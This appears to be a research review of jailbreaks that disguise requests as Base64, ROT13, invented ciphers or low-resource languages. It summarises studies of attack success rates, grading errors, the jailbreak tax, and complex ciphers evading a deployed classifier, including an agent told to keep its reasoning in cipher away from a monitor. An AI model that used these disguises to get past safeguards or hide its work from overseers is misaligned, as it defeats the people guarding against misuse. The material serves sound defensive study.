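# Defending Language Models Against Encoded, Enciphered and Unanticipated Jailbreaks

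## How models refuse and how a request can be disguised

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude on these models and train the models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Anthropic, which develops Claude, describes jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards".

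Many jailbreaks manipulate the content of a conversation through role-play or false claims of authority. Others keep the request the same but change its form. A user might write the question in a computer encoding, a made-up cipher, a language with little presence online, or a layout the developer never considered. A defender can train against disguises that have already appeared, but new ones are harder to defend against because there is no obvious limit to how many are possible.

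### Learning to refuse

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text and other material over weeks or months. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, whenever its predictions are wrong. The resulting base model has learned much that nobody set out to teach it, including data formats, classical ciphers and bits of many languages, and it has no particular tendency to refuse requests.

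Models learn to refuse in a later stage of training. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training shifts the weights towards the kind of answer they rated highly. Safety training is the part of this stage that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers also use adversarial training, by constructing jailbreaks themselves and training the model to refuse them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so they keep patching the failures attackers have found while attackers look for new ones.

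Safety training gives a model a tendency to refuse, extrapolated from examples, and nobody can tell from the examples alone how far it extends. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) coined the term "mismatched generalization" for cases where a model's abilities extend to some form of input but its safety training does not.

### Filters and probes around the model

Developers of commercial systems usually add safeguards around the model so that one layer may catch what another misses, an approach called defence in depth. The most common safeguard is a classifier, a separate model that labels prompts or answers as harmful or harmless. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, added two to a Claude model. The input classifier checks the prompt, and the output classifier rescores the answer at every token, so the system can stop a reply mid-sentence.

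An input classifier has to judge a strange-looking prompt without seeing how the model answers it. An output classifier sees only the answer, which may look harmless on its own, for example because the prompt defined code words. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore tried an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together.

A probe sits inside the model. While a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, its activations. To make the simplest probe, a researcher picks a layer, records the activations for many harmful and harmless prompts, and fits a linear classifier to them. If *h* is the list of activations, the probe computes

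score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *w* and *b* are numbers learned from the examples and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The attraction for anyone worried about disguises is plain. A model has to work out what an encoded request means in order to answer it, and a probe might pick up that meaning even when the visible text is gibberish.

A probe might also pick up only keywords, which encoding removes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) warns that in most collections of test prompts, the harmful ones use visibly different words from the harmless ones, so a probe that scores well may only be detecting those words.

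Probes need little extra computation because they reuse what the model computes anyway. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for a Reflection AI model and ran it on one additional processor. With 64 simultaneous users, the system's output slowed by 0.6%. The probe, which was more complex than a linear probe, detected 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test transcripts. A second language model that read the same transcripts as text detected 72.7%. The result concerns misuse in hacking tasks and does not show how well the probe would work against a cipher.

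### Disguises, shown on harmless text

An encoding is a fixed public rule for rewriting text in other symbols. The standard example is Base64, which engineers use to pass data through systems that accept only ordinary printable characters, not to keep it secret. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) sets out the rule. A computer stores the word "Cat" as 24 bits, eight for each letter. Base64 splits those bits into four groups of six, reads each group as a number from 0 to 63, and replaces it with the corresponding character in a table of 64.

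| Step | Result for "Cat" |
|---|---|
| Three groups of eight bits | 01000011 01100001 01110100 |
| The same bits in four groups of six | 010000 110110 000101 110100 |
| As numbers | 16, 54, 5, 52 |
| Characters from the table | Q, 2, F, 0 |

Base64 encodes "Cat" as "Q2F0", and anyone can decode it without a key. Josefsson cautions that the encoding hides text from the eye but provides no real confidentiality.

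A cipher is a rule for disguising text. ROT13, a very simple cipher, replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet, wrapping round at the end, so "Hello" becomes "Uryyb". Because the alphabet has 26 letters, applying ROT13 twice restores the original. Base64 and ROT13 are both old and widely documented, and they will have appeared many times in a large model's pretraining data.

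People can also invent a cipher on the spot and explain it in the prompt. For example, the rule "write each word backwards and replace the vowels a, e, i, o, u with the digits 1 to 5" turns "Hello" into "4ll2H". That exact rule may not appear anywhere in the training data, but a capable model can follow it from the description.

Translation works differently because no symbol-by-symbol rule connects the two texts. It keeps the meaning but changes nearly all the words. Low-resource languages, which have little text available for training models, are of most interest here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses Swahili to illustrate the technique.

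Wei and colleagues sorted text disguises by level, from single characters (Morse code, or digits in place of similar-looking letters) through words (Pig Latin, or a rare synonym for a common word) to whole prompts (translation). They also included changes of style or format that leave every word readable, such as a request for the answer in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. An unusual format can help a request avoid refusal simply because the safety training contained no refusals in that format.

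Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) summarise this in *SoK*, a survey of the field. The attacker takes a harmful prompt *P* that the model would refuse, chooses a transformation *T*, and sends *T*(*P*) instead. The attack succeeds if the model's response fulfils the intent of *P*. This requires that the model can recover the meaning of *T*(*P*) and that the safeguards fail to act on it.

### Known attacks, new variants and unlisted kinds

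If a developer has trained a model to refuse harmful requests in base64 and ROT13, a test with base64 prompts repeats an attack from the training data. A good score shows that the training worked, which is useful to know but unsurprising.

A model that refuses harmful requests in a new variant of a known disguise has learned something broader than the two disguises it was trained on. For example, a shift of seven letters uses the same method as ROT13 but produces different text. There are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, ways to substitute the letters of the alphabet for one another, which is far too many to list. But one short program can generate as many examples as training requires.

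In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, including 17 transformations of text or media such as base64 and ROT13, and counted over 100 million valid combinations. They mostly adapted published prompts instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have patched the exact wording of widely circulated prompts. In their experience, the underlying mechanism still works when it is built into a new prompt. However, a developer who knows the 67 blocks can generate the same combinations.

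If an attack is of a kind nobody has listed, the defender has no examples of it and no program for generating them. Only this case tests robustness to unknown attacks, because success against a known attack or a new variant of one may come from already knowing how the attack works.

Researchers cannot directly test a defense against unanticipated attacks, because writing an attack into a test requires anticipating it. One way to approximate such a test is to withhold a whole body of data from training and treat it as unknown. *Latent Undertow* (2026) describes probes trained on 29 public datasets. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the probes scored 99.80%, which means that a randomly chosen malicious prompt almost always ranked above a randomly chosen benign one. The paper also describes a harder test that leaves one entire dataset out of training and uses it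 for testing, so the test prompts are out-of-distribution, that is, unlike the examples the probe was trained on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on safeguards for Google's models, concludes that such shifts remain difficult for both probes and language-model classifiers.

Whether an attack counts as new also depends on how finely one sorts attacks into kinds. Someone who treats all letter substitution as one kind will call an invented alphabet a variant, while a developer whose data held only Morse code and ROT13 might call it new. Claims that a defence withstands "novel" jailbreaks often depend on this choice. What counts as novel also changes over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes Morse code and low-resource languages in a table of jailbreak techniques and notes that many leading models now resist most of the techniques in it, while new ones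 keep appearing.

### What the usual figures measure

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful content. It depends on how success is judged. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer, regardless of quality. Timm and colleagues required three automated graders to agree that a response was compliant, relevant and sufficiently complete. They checked the graders against 600 attempts labelled by hand. The graders missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes, so the automated rate is too low when attacks on a model often succeed.

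The number of tries matters just as much. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *Second Key Update* that attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time at prompt injection, a related attack in which someone inserts instructions into the material that a model reads. If the tries were independent, a success rate of less than 7% per try would be enough to produce that result. A defence that stops most single tries can therefore still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

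A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain. For the most serious misuse, such a strategy matters more than a single leaked answer. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because an untrained person would need many detailed, correct answers in a row to carry out a complicated scientific process, and could not tell which answers were wrong. Researchers set different thresholds for what counts as universal. Timm and colleagues require an attack success rate above 75% in at least one of five domains.

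These figures mean little without the rate of false positives, the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, because a filter that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero. Most classifiers and probes produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system intervenes. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues reported that their classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues later reduced the rate to 0.05%, or 500 per million. Alfano and colleagues set a limit of 5% for their probe, but they used benign examples chosen to be hard, so their percentage is not comparable with the other two.

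In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it had changed a system that had been handing biology questions over to a less capable model. The change cut these handovers by about 85% in the company's tests, and Anthropic expected users to notice the benefit in everyday matters such as reading lab results. Disguised requests make it harder to block misuse without also refusing legitimate questions, since programmers often have good reason to paste base64 and Swahili speakers naturally ask questions in Swahili.

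### What the attacker knows

A static test runs a fixed list of known attacks against a defence. It is easy to run and repeat, and it lets researchers compare models. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or optimizes the attack against the particular defence under test, using the result of each attempt to change the next.

How well that works depends partly on what the attacker can see. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access:

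- With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can observe the model's internal states. They can also calculate how a small change in the prompt would alter the output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this.
- With black-box access to scores, the attacker sees the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs, but nothing inside it. A refusal that is becoming less likely shows up in the numbers before it shows up in the text.
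- With black-box access to answers only, the attacker sees the finished text. This is the position of an ordinary chatbot user, and even here each refusal gives something away.

Attackers in the last group also differ in what they can edit. Those in the study by Wei and colleagues could not edit the developer's standing instructions or the earlier turns of a conversation. Customers who reach a model through a programming interface can often edit both, and some of the building blocks that Timm and colleagues collected rely on this access.

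An attacker's knowledge of the defence is separate from their access to the model. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the system works and has ample computing power, a convention that computer security took from the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. This assumption is too pessimistic for many real attackers, but a defence that passes under it has shown some strength of its own, rather than merely benefiting from the attacker's ignorance. Static tests do not give this assurance because, as Nasr and colleagues observe, their prompts are typically ones that worked against some earlier model at the time of publication, and a defender may have seen them all.

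In July 2026 Timm and colleagues ran a large static test of this sort. They sent 1,500 jailbreak variants, 500 of them assembled by an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems with permission, to find their weaknesses), to the leading models of four companies. They found no universal jailbreak in any domain for two of the models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The FAR.AI team took this as a sign of greater robustness to common attacks but wrote that it did not guarantee security. Both statements seem right, but it is hard to tell how well results on today's attacks predict robustness to future ones.

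## Experiments with encodings and ciphers

In the spring of 2023, Wei and colleagues tried disguised requests on three models released within the previous two months: Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Newer models have since replaced these, so the success rates are out of date. The design is still worth knowing because the researchers tested the parts of an encoded prompt separately.

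The team started with 32 harmful requests that the two companies had used in their own safety testing. They presented each request in 30 ways, including an unaltered control and several weakened versions of the attacks. They did the same with a harmless question about unicorns, to check that the models could still answer. The researchers then ran the three strongest attacks on another 317 requests, which GPT-4 had generated and which they did not look at until they had collected the data.

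The researchers labelled about 5,500 responses by hand because many were encoded or full of errors. They marked each response as a refusal, a harmful answer on the topic, or unclear. The unclear label covered answers to a different question and replies from a model that had not understood the prompt.

For base64, they varied whether the question was encoded, whether the prompt asked for an encoded answer, or both. These are the shares of the 32 requests that got a harmful answer:

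| Form of the prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question, plain answer | 3% | 0% |
| Base64 question, plain answer | 9% | 0% |
| Plain question, base64 answer | 6% | 3% |
| Base64 question, base64 answer | 34% | 38% |

Wei and colleagues concluded that encoding the question matters more than encoding the answer, but the evidence for this is weak. Out of 32 requests, encoding only the question succeeded three times against GPT-4 and encoding only the answer succeeded twice, while for Claude the order was reversed. The evidence that encoding both helps is much stronger, since successes against Claude rose from at most one to twelve. The researchers took this as a sign that a half-written answer helps to trigger a refusal, but less so in base64 than in plain English.

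Base64 alone was much weaker than the strongest attacks. Prompts that combined it with instructions about wording and format got harmful answers to about nine in ten of the 317 requests. An attacker who picked the best of the tested attacks for each request would have succeeded on 96% of requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

### Two explanations and what they predict

Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Wei and colleagues use the term "competing objectives" for cases where a prompt sets these aims against one another, for example with style rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal. If this conflict explains the harmful answers, the content of the rules should matter, and it did. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 25% of the requests when the rules discouraged the language of refusal, and to none when the researchers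 reversed the rules to encourage apologies and disclaimers.

Their other explanation, mismatched generalization, predicts that a disguise works only on a model that can read it and whose safety training has not covered it. Base64 should therefore work better on a model strong enough to decode it than on a weaker one. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an unclear response to 91% of the base64 requests and a harmful answer to 3%. GPT-4, which could read base64, gave a harmful answer to 34%. With ROT13, most of GPT-4's responses were unclear, as were 91% of Claude's.

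The explanation also implies that a developer can fix a particular weakness by training the model on it. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack in the study, including some that worked well on GPT-4, and there was evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. The training also made Claude refuse even the unicorn question when it came in a role-play prompt, and it did not protect against base64 attacks.

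Both explanations can apply to the same prompt. A request for an encoded answer makes an ordinary refusal awkward, and safety training may not have covered such cases. The researchers could not inspect the companies' training data, so they had only indirect evidence for either explanation.

From this they argued that scale alone would not solve the problem. If the cause is competing objectives, a larger model trained towards the same objectives will have the same conflict. If the cause is mismatched generalization, a larger model may be more vulnerable, because it learns more formats in pretraining than anyone thinks to cover in safety training. They guessed that GPT-5 might be able to follow instructions in ROT13. They proposed "safety-capability parity", in which safeguards are as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that cannot read base64 cannot recognize a harmful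 request written in it.

The argument is sound, but it concerns only scale. Developers could still widen the safety training as the model grows. The results of the two models that held up best in FAR.AI's test, which included base64 and ROT13, suggest that safeguards can keep up with at least the well-known encodings.

Tests on weak models remain a poor guide to how strong models will respond, because an encoded attack that fails on a model that cannot decode it may work on one that can. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that none of the open models it tested could decode ROT13, and that Llama-3.1-8B could not decode base64 either.

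### When a garbled answer counts as a success

Wei and colleagues did not assess the quality of the harmful answers. Many other researchers used automated graders, the crudest of which search a response for stock refusal phrases and count it as a successful jailbreak if they find none. Ciphers easily produce false successes with these graders, because a model that cannot decode a prompt may produce gibberish, repeat the ciphertext or answer a different question, none of which contains a refusal.

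In *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) became suspicious when they tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic. The original paper had reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4 and showed the beginning of what looked like a dangerous answer. The full answers Souly and colleagues got were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

They built StrongREJECT, a set of 313 forbidden questions with checkable answers and a grader to go with it. The grader is a language model that reads the question and the response and decides whether the response is a refusal. It also rates the response from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is, and these ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

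score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Suppose a response is not a refusal and gets 2 out of 5 for specificity and 4 out of 5 for being convincing. The rescaled ratings are 0.25 and 0.75, so the score is 0.5. Fluent nonsense with no refusal in it can score as low as a refusal.

Five paid labellers rated 1,361 responses to check the grader. On the scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overrated the responses by 0.48 on average, while the StrongREJECT grader overrated them by 0.01. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the phrase search's ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the labellers' ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT's.

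A low score can mean that a model was unwilling to help or that it was unable to. Souly and colleagues separated the two by testing 37 jailbreaks on questions that the models would have answered without one. They sent forbidden questions to Dolphin, an open model trained not to refuse, and harmless exam questions to GPT-4o. In both cases, the jailbreaks that drew the fewest refusals from ordinary models tended to make the answers worse.

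The researchers measured refusals in this comparison with the phrase search, and an unreadable cipher does well on that measure because gibberish contains no refusal. Some of the pattern may therefore come from disguises that the models could not read. That would still be a loss for the attacker, but it would disappear once models learned to decode the disguises.

Grading remains shaky. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, kept the grading instructions fixed and changed only the model that did the grading. The reported success rate of one attack, which was not a cipher, ranged from 6% to 88%. They also tried the StrongREJECT rubric with three small models as graders, and these gave refusals a score of about 0.3 on average when the right score was 0. (Souly and colleagues had used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini.)

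Davis and colleagues propose a different method, in which a model receives only the response and reconstructs the question it would answer. Further comparisons test whether that question matches the original. The model cannot reconstruct a question from a garbled reply, so such a reply counts as a failed attack. The method narrowed the range from 82 percentage points to 12, but missed some attacks that had succeeded.

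### When refusal is mistaken for safety

Grading errors can also make a defence look stronger than it is. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes, replaced their letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, and sent both sets to four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights each.

In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. When the requests were disguised, it refused 99% of both. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the disguised harmful requests and 30% of the disguised harmless ones. A test with only harmful prompts would rank Llama as safer than Qwen, even though Llama no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

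Much of Llama's behaviour did not depend on the text being encoded. When the researchers put unaltered text into their prompt template, which announced an encoding and asked the model to work with it, Llama refused 83% of the harmless requests. A developer could get an excellent score on a test of encoded attacks by training a model to refuse anything that mentions an encoding, but that model would also refuse programmers' ordinary questions about base64.

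Zhang and colleagues also followed another model, Tülu-3-8B, through the published stages of its post-training. They measured how much more often it refused harmful requests than harmless ones. Between the first and last stages, this difference grew by 25 percentage points in plain text and by 26 in the disguise. The training improved the model's judgement of plain and disguised requests about equally, but its judgement of disguised requests started about 35 points behind and stayed there. In this one small model, safety training reached the encoding but left a large gap, so it is too strong to describe mismatched generalization as safety training not reaching the encoding.

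### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave a name and a formula to the loss that Souly and colleagues had noticed. The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's accuracy that a jailbreak destroys:

tax = (accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) / accuracy without it

If a model answers 80% of questions correctly without a jailbreak and 60% with one, its accuracy falls by 20 percentage points, a quarter of the original 80%, so the jailbreak tax is 25%.

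To measure how accurately a jailbroken model answers, researchers need questions with known answers, and it takes an expert to grade instructions for a weapon. Nikolić and colleagues avoided this problem by making models refuse questions on harmless subjects. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions on mathematics or biology, then jailbroke the models and graded their answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to mention bombs or drugs, which triggered the model's ordinary refusals.

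The tax varied widely among the eight attacks tested. Filling the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions reduced accuracy very little, while having another model rewrite the prompt repeatedly reduced it by up to 92%. An attack's success rate did not predict its tax. The tax also did not fall as the Llama models grew from 8 to 405 billion weights, or rise as the mathematics got harder.

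The eight attacks included translation but no ciphers. If the results had also held for ciphers on newer models, they would have been reassuring, because an attacker who needed an elaborate disguise to get past the filters would have ended up with a much less capable model.

### Twenty-eight jailbreaks on newer models

In May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic published *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, which tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most came from people attacking real safeguards, either through Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses, or through expert red-teaming. The rest came from published research. Nineteen used what the paper calls ciphers, a category that includes encodings such as base64 and Morse code, as well as schemes that stack several layers and also disguise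 the answer. The other nine used role-play, misleading instructions or strings of text found by a computer search.

The researchers applied these jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks, mostly in biology, because many of the jailbreaks had been developed against safeguards for biological weapons. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking, such as telling the model to decode the whole text before thinking about it, and reported the best result. They ran Opus 4.6 a second time with its thinking set to the maximum, so that it could reason at length before answering.

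Averaged over the benchmarks, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy and Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost 7.7%. These are relative losses, calculated like the jailbreak tax. In percentage points, the average drops were 20.4 for Haiku and 7.1 for Opus. The table gives accuracy without a jailbreak, average accuracy over all 28 jailbreaks, and the relative losses calculated from the published accuracies.

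| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5 | Relative loss | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6 → 39.1 | 39.5% | 92.4 → 87.3 | 5.5% |
| WMDP Bio (biology knowledge) | 82.2 → 55.1 | 33.0% | 89.9 → 87.8 | 2.3% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9 → 32.7 | 31.7% | 71.9 → 67.4 | 6.3% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7 → 37.5 | 30.2% | 66.7 → 66.7 | 0.0% |
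| CloningScenarios (planning DNA cloning) | 57.6 → 39.7 | 31.1% | 97.0 → 73.2 | 24.5% |

Opus 4.6's average relative loss comes mostly from CloningScenarios. Without that benchmark, it would be about 3.5%, while Haiku's would hardly change. For someone worried about misuse, the remaining accuracy matters more than the loss. On every benchmark, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking was more accurate under an average jailbreak than Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model in the test, was without one.

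The measurements have biases in both directions. The two-step versions of the test may understate the loss because they showed the model the answer options in plain text. A model that could not read a four-option question at all would still be right about a quarter of the time, and a real attacker asking an open question has no options to provide. However, Zhu and colleagues calculated accuracy over all the questions, so a refusal counted as a wrong answer even if the model could have solved the problem. Nikolić and colleagues had left refusals out.

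The difference in attacks may explain why the two studies disagree about stronger models. When another model rewrites a question, it can lose or change information that even a stronger model could not recover. A cipher preserves every letter, so it degrades the model's answers less once the model can decode it. Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models, and they assume that results on harmless biology carry over to harmful biology.

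They conclude that developers should not count on the jailbreak tax in a safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to release. This seems right for single questions. A developer who still wants to rely on the tax would have to measure it for the particular model, jailbreak and task.

### What makes a disguise costly

Failures to decode explain much of the loss. Zhu and colleagues examined GPQA Diamond transcripts from three of the models and found that success at decoding correlated strongly with success on the questions (r = 0.793). Opus 4.5 decoded four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The stronger models easily handled base64, Morse code and digits in place of letters, but a few of the most complicated ciphers were hard for all of them.

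The best way to prompt a model varied with this ability. Haiku 4.5 most often did best when asked for the answer directly, and Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking when told to decode first.

The model also tended to lose more accuracy when a jailbreak added more tokens to the prompt, with a rank correlation of 0.69 over all benchmarks and 0.85 on GPQA Diamond. The correlation held within the ciphers and within the other jailbreaks, so it is not only due to ciphers tending to be longer.

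The researchers measured how improbable each disguised prompt was under Sonnet 4.5 and, surprisingly, found no significant correlation with the loss in accuracy. This matters for unanticipated attacks because a defender might hope that an unfamiliar cipher would confuse the model as much as the filter. The measure is rough, however, because a text in a rare script can be quite predictable if the same few symbols recur, even when nobody has used that script as a cipher before.

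The jailbreaks lowered the models' scores more on questions that need reasoning than on questions that need recall. Zhu and colleagues measured how much reasoning before answering improved scores on each benchmark without a jailbreak. The gain was 1 percentage point on WMDP Bio and 25 on GPQA Diamond. With the jailbreaks, the average relative loss across all the models was 12.0% on WMDP Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. The pattern was clear for the three strongest models but absent for Haiku 4.5, which often failed at decoding and so never reached the reasoning. The researchers call the result suggestive because the correlation rests on only five benchmarks, which also differ in subject and length.

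Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers tested nine of the jailbreaks on a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. The model worked as an agent, using tools and delegating parts of open-ended biology tasks to other copies of itself. At first it decoded its instructions once and then worked in plain text, which a monitor could have read and stopped. The researchers therefore instructed it to keep its reasoning and messages in cipher.

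The agent's average relative loss was 40%, with a loss of only 1.7% for ROT13 and 60.7% for Morse code. The agent did not always stay in cipher as instructed, and between a quarter and three quarters of its turns included plain text, depending on the cipher. The true loss could be higher than 40%, because an agent that stayed in cipher throughout might do worse, or lower, because a determined attacker would look for better instructions than the researchers' first attempt.

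### Evading the classifier and paying for it

Most of the 28 jailbreaks would have failed against Anthropic's current safeguards. Zhu and colleagues applied each one to 25 harmful biology prompts on three models and ran Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier on the results. For each jailbreak, they compared the share of exchanges that got past the classifier with the drop in accuracy it caused on the harmless benchmarks.

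Simple ciphers barely reduced the model's accuracy, but they almost never got past the classifier. Some complex ciphers got between 52% and 92% of exchanges past it, but reduced the model's accuracy by roughly a third. Other jailbreaks also reduced accuracy and were still caught. An attacker who relied on ciphers therefore had to give up accuracy to evade the classifier, although an attack developed by automated optimization against the classifier evaded it almost entirely.

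The evasion figures include exchanges in which the model refused, or misread the cipher and answered with something harmless, so they are not attack success rates. Both outcomes are likely with a cipher that reduces the model's accuracy by a third. It is not known how many of the evading exchanges contained useful harmful information. With 25 prompts, each prompt changes the evasion rate by 4 percentage points.

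The trade-off exists because the model has trouble with the ciphers that evade the classifier, and the trend from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 suggests that later models will have less trouble. If the classifier did not improve at the same time, an attacker would be able to evade it without hampering the model as much.

### Who gains from better decoding

A model that can read a cipher can also recognize a harmful request written in it, so better decoding could in principle help defenders as much as attackers. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, can decode a request and then refuse it.

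But a model's ability to read an encoded request is separate from its ability to refuse it. Zhang and colleagues also wrote their requests in Unicode's bold mathematical letters. Three of their four models could read these perfectly, but those three differed widely in how often they refused. Qwen2.5-7B's refusals of harmful requests fell only from 92% in plain text to 86% in bold letters, while Tülu-3-8B's fell from 95% to 44% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 92% to 59%. These are small models, and a response that is not a refusal may still be useless, but mismatched generalization predicts this pattern.

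Filters have the same problem, made harder because a filter is usually smaller than the model it protects. One remedy is to decode each prompt and give the filter the plain version. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eleven disguises on models that accept images as well as text. Decoding made most of the disguises much less effective when used alone. But an attacker who could choose the best disguise for each request still succeeded on 68% of requests to one model and 70% to another, even against the strongest filter with decoding. Decoding also caused the filters to block more harmless requests in nearly every combination of filter and model. It can even remove information the filter needs, as when the decoded summary of an image contains less of the original request than a transcript does.

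On this evidence, better decoding helps the attacker first. Models get better at decoding as they improve generally, and this immediately makes disguised questions easier for them to answer. The defender benefits only after training the model to refuse harmful requests it has decoded and making the filter able to read encoded text about as well as the model, which takes extra work and computing power.

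Better decoding may help the defender more on long tasks. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the agent translated its instructions and then worked in plain English unless it was made to keep using the cipher. Even a monitor that could not read the cipher would have had some readable evidence. To prevent this, the attacker has to make the agent work in cipher throughout, which still made its work much worse for most of the ciphers tested.

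## Experiments with low-resource languages

In October 2023, two research groups reported that people could get harmful answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 by translating requests into low-resource languages, which have little text online. Other researchers have since run one group's prompts on newer models. This makes low-resource languages the best-documented case of what happens after a gap in safety training becomes public.

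### The 2023 experiments

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a public test set, into 12 languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4 without any other jailbreak wording and translated the answers back. They then labelled each answer by hand as harmful, a refusal or unclear, as Wei and colleagues had done.

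| Languages | Success rate in each language | Success in at least one of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | Zulu 53%, Scots Gaelic 43%, Hmong 29%, Guarani 16% | 79% |
| Mid-resource | Bengali 13%, Thai 10%, Hebrew 7%, Ukrainian 2% | 22% |
| High-resource | Hindi 7%, Arabic 4%, Mandarin 3%, Italian 1% | 11% |

The rate in English was 1%. The last column describes an attacker who tries all four translations and succeeds if any one of them works. The paper contrasts the resulting 79% with rates below 15% in every mid- and high-resource language, but those rates allow only one try. The combined rate for the high-resource group is 11%, so the gap is large even when the attacker can try several languages in both groups.

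Switching languages helped the attacker a great deal. The combined success rate was 79%, close to the 84% expected if success in one low-resource language were independent of success in another.

A low attack success rate did not always mean that GPT-4 had refused. It refused only 5% of the Hmong requests, but two-thirds of its Hmong answers were unclear, often because it named the language or translated the request instead of answering. The harmful answers were also less detailed than those from an English role-play jailbreak. Souly and colleagues repeated the Scots Gaelic attack and got little useful information. The 79% success rate is therefore better evidence that GPT-4 failed to refuse than that it gave useful help.

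Base64 on its own worked on only 0.2% of the same instructions. A few months earlier, it had worked on about a third of the requests that Wei and colleagues sent to an older version of GPT-4. Yong and colleagues suggested that OpenAI might have added protection against published attacks like this one. The two studies used different requests, so the comparison is loose, but the drop is consistent with OpenAI having defended against Base64 and not against translation, a similar attack. Yong and colleagues told OpenAI about the translation problem before they published.

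For *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), Deng, Zhang and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 English prompts into nine languages, creating MultiJail, a dataset that has become a standard test. They called a language low-resource if it made up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. By that rule, Bengali is low-resource despite its hundreds of millions of speakers, though Yong and colleagues had classed it as mid-resource.

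GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 10.2% of the prompts in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese), 3.6% in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, and 1% in English. An attacker who could try all nine translations would have succeeded on 27.3% of the prompts. Adding a popular English jailbreak prompt raised that figure to 79.05%, almost identical to the 79.04% that Yong and colleagues reported without an added jailbreak.

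Both groups tested the same version of GPT-4 and got similar results for Bengali (13.3% and 12.7%). The much higher rates for Zulu and Scots Gaelic are therefore probably due more to the languages than to the prompts or the grading. MultiJail contains neither language, so later studies that rely on it leave out the two languages in which GPT-4 was most vulnerable in the 2023 results.

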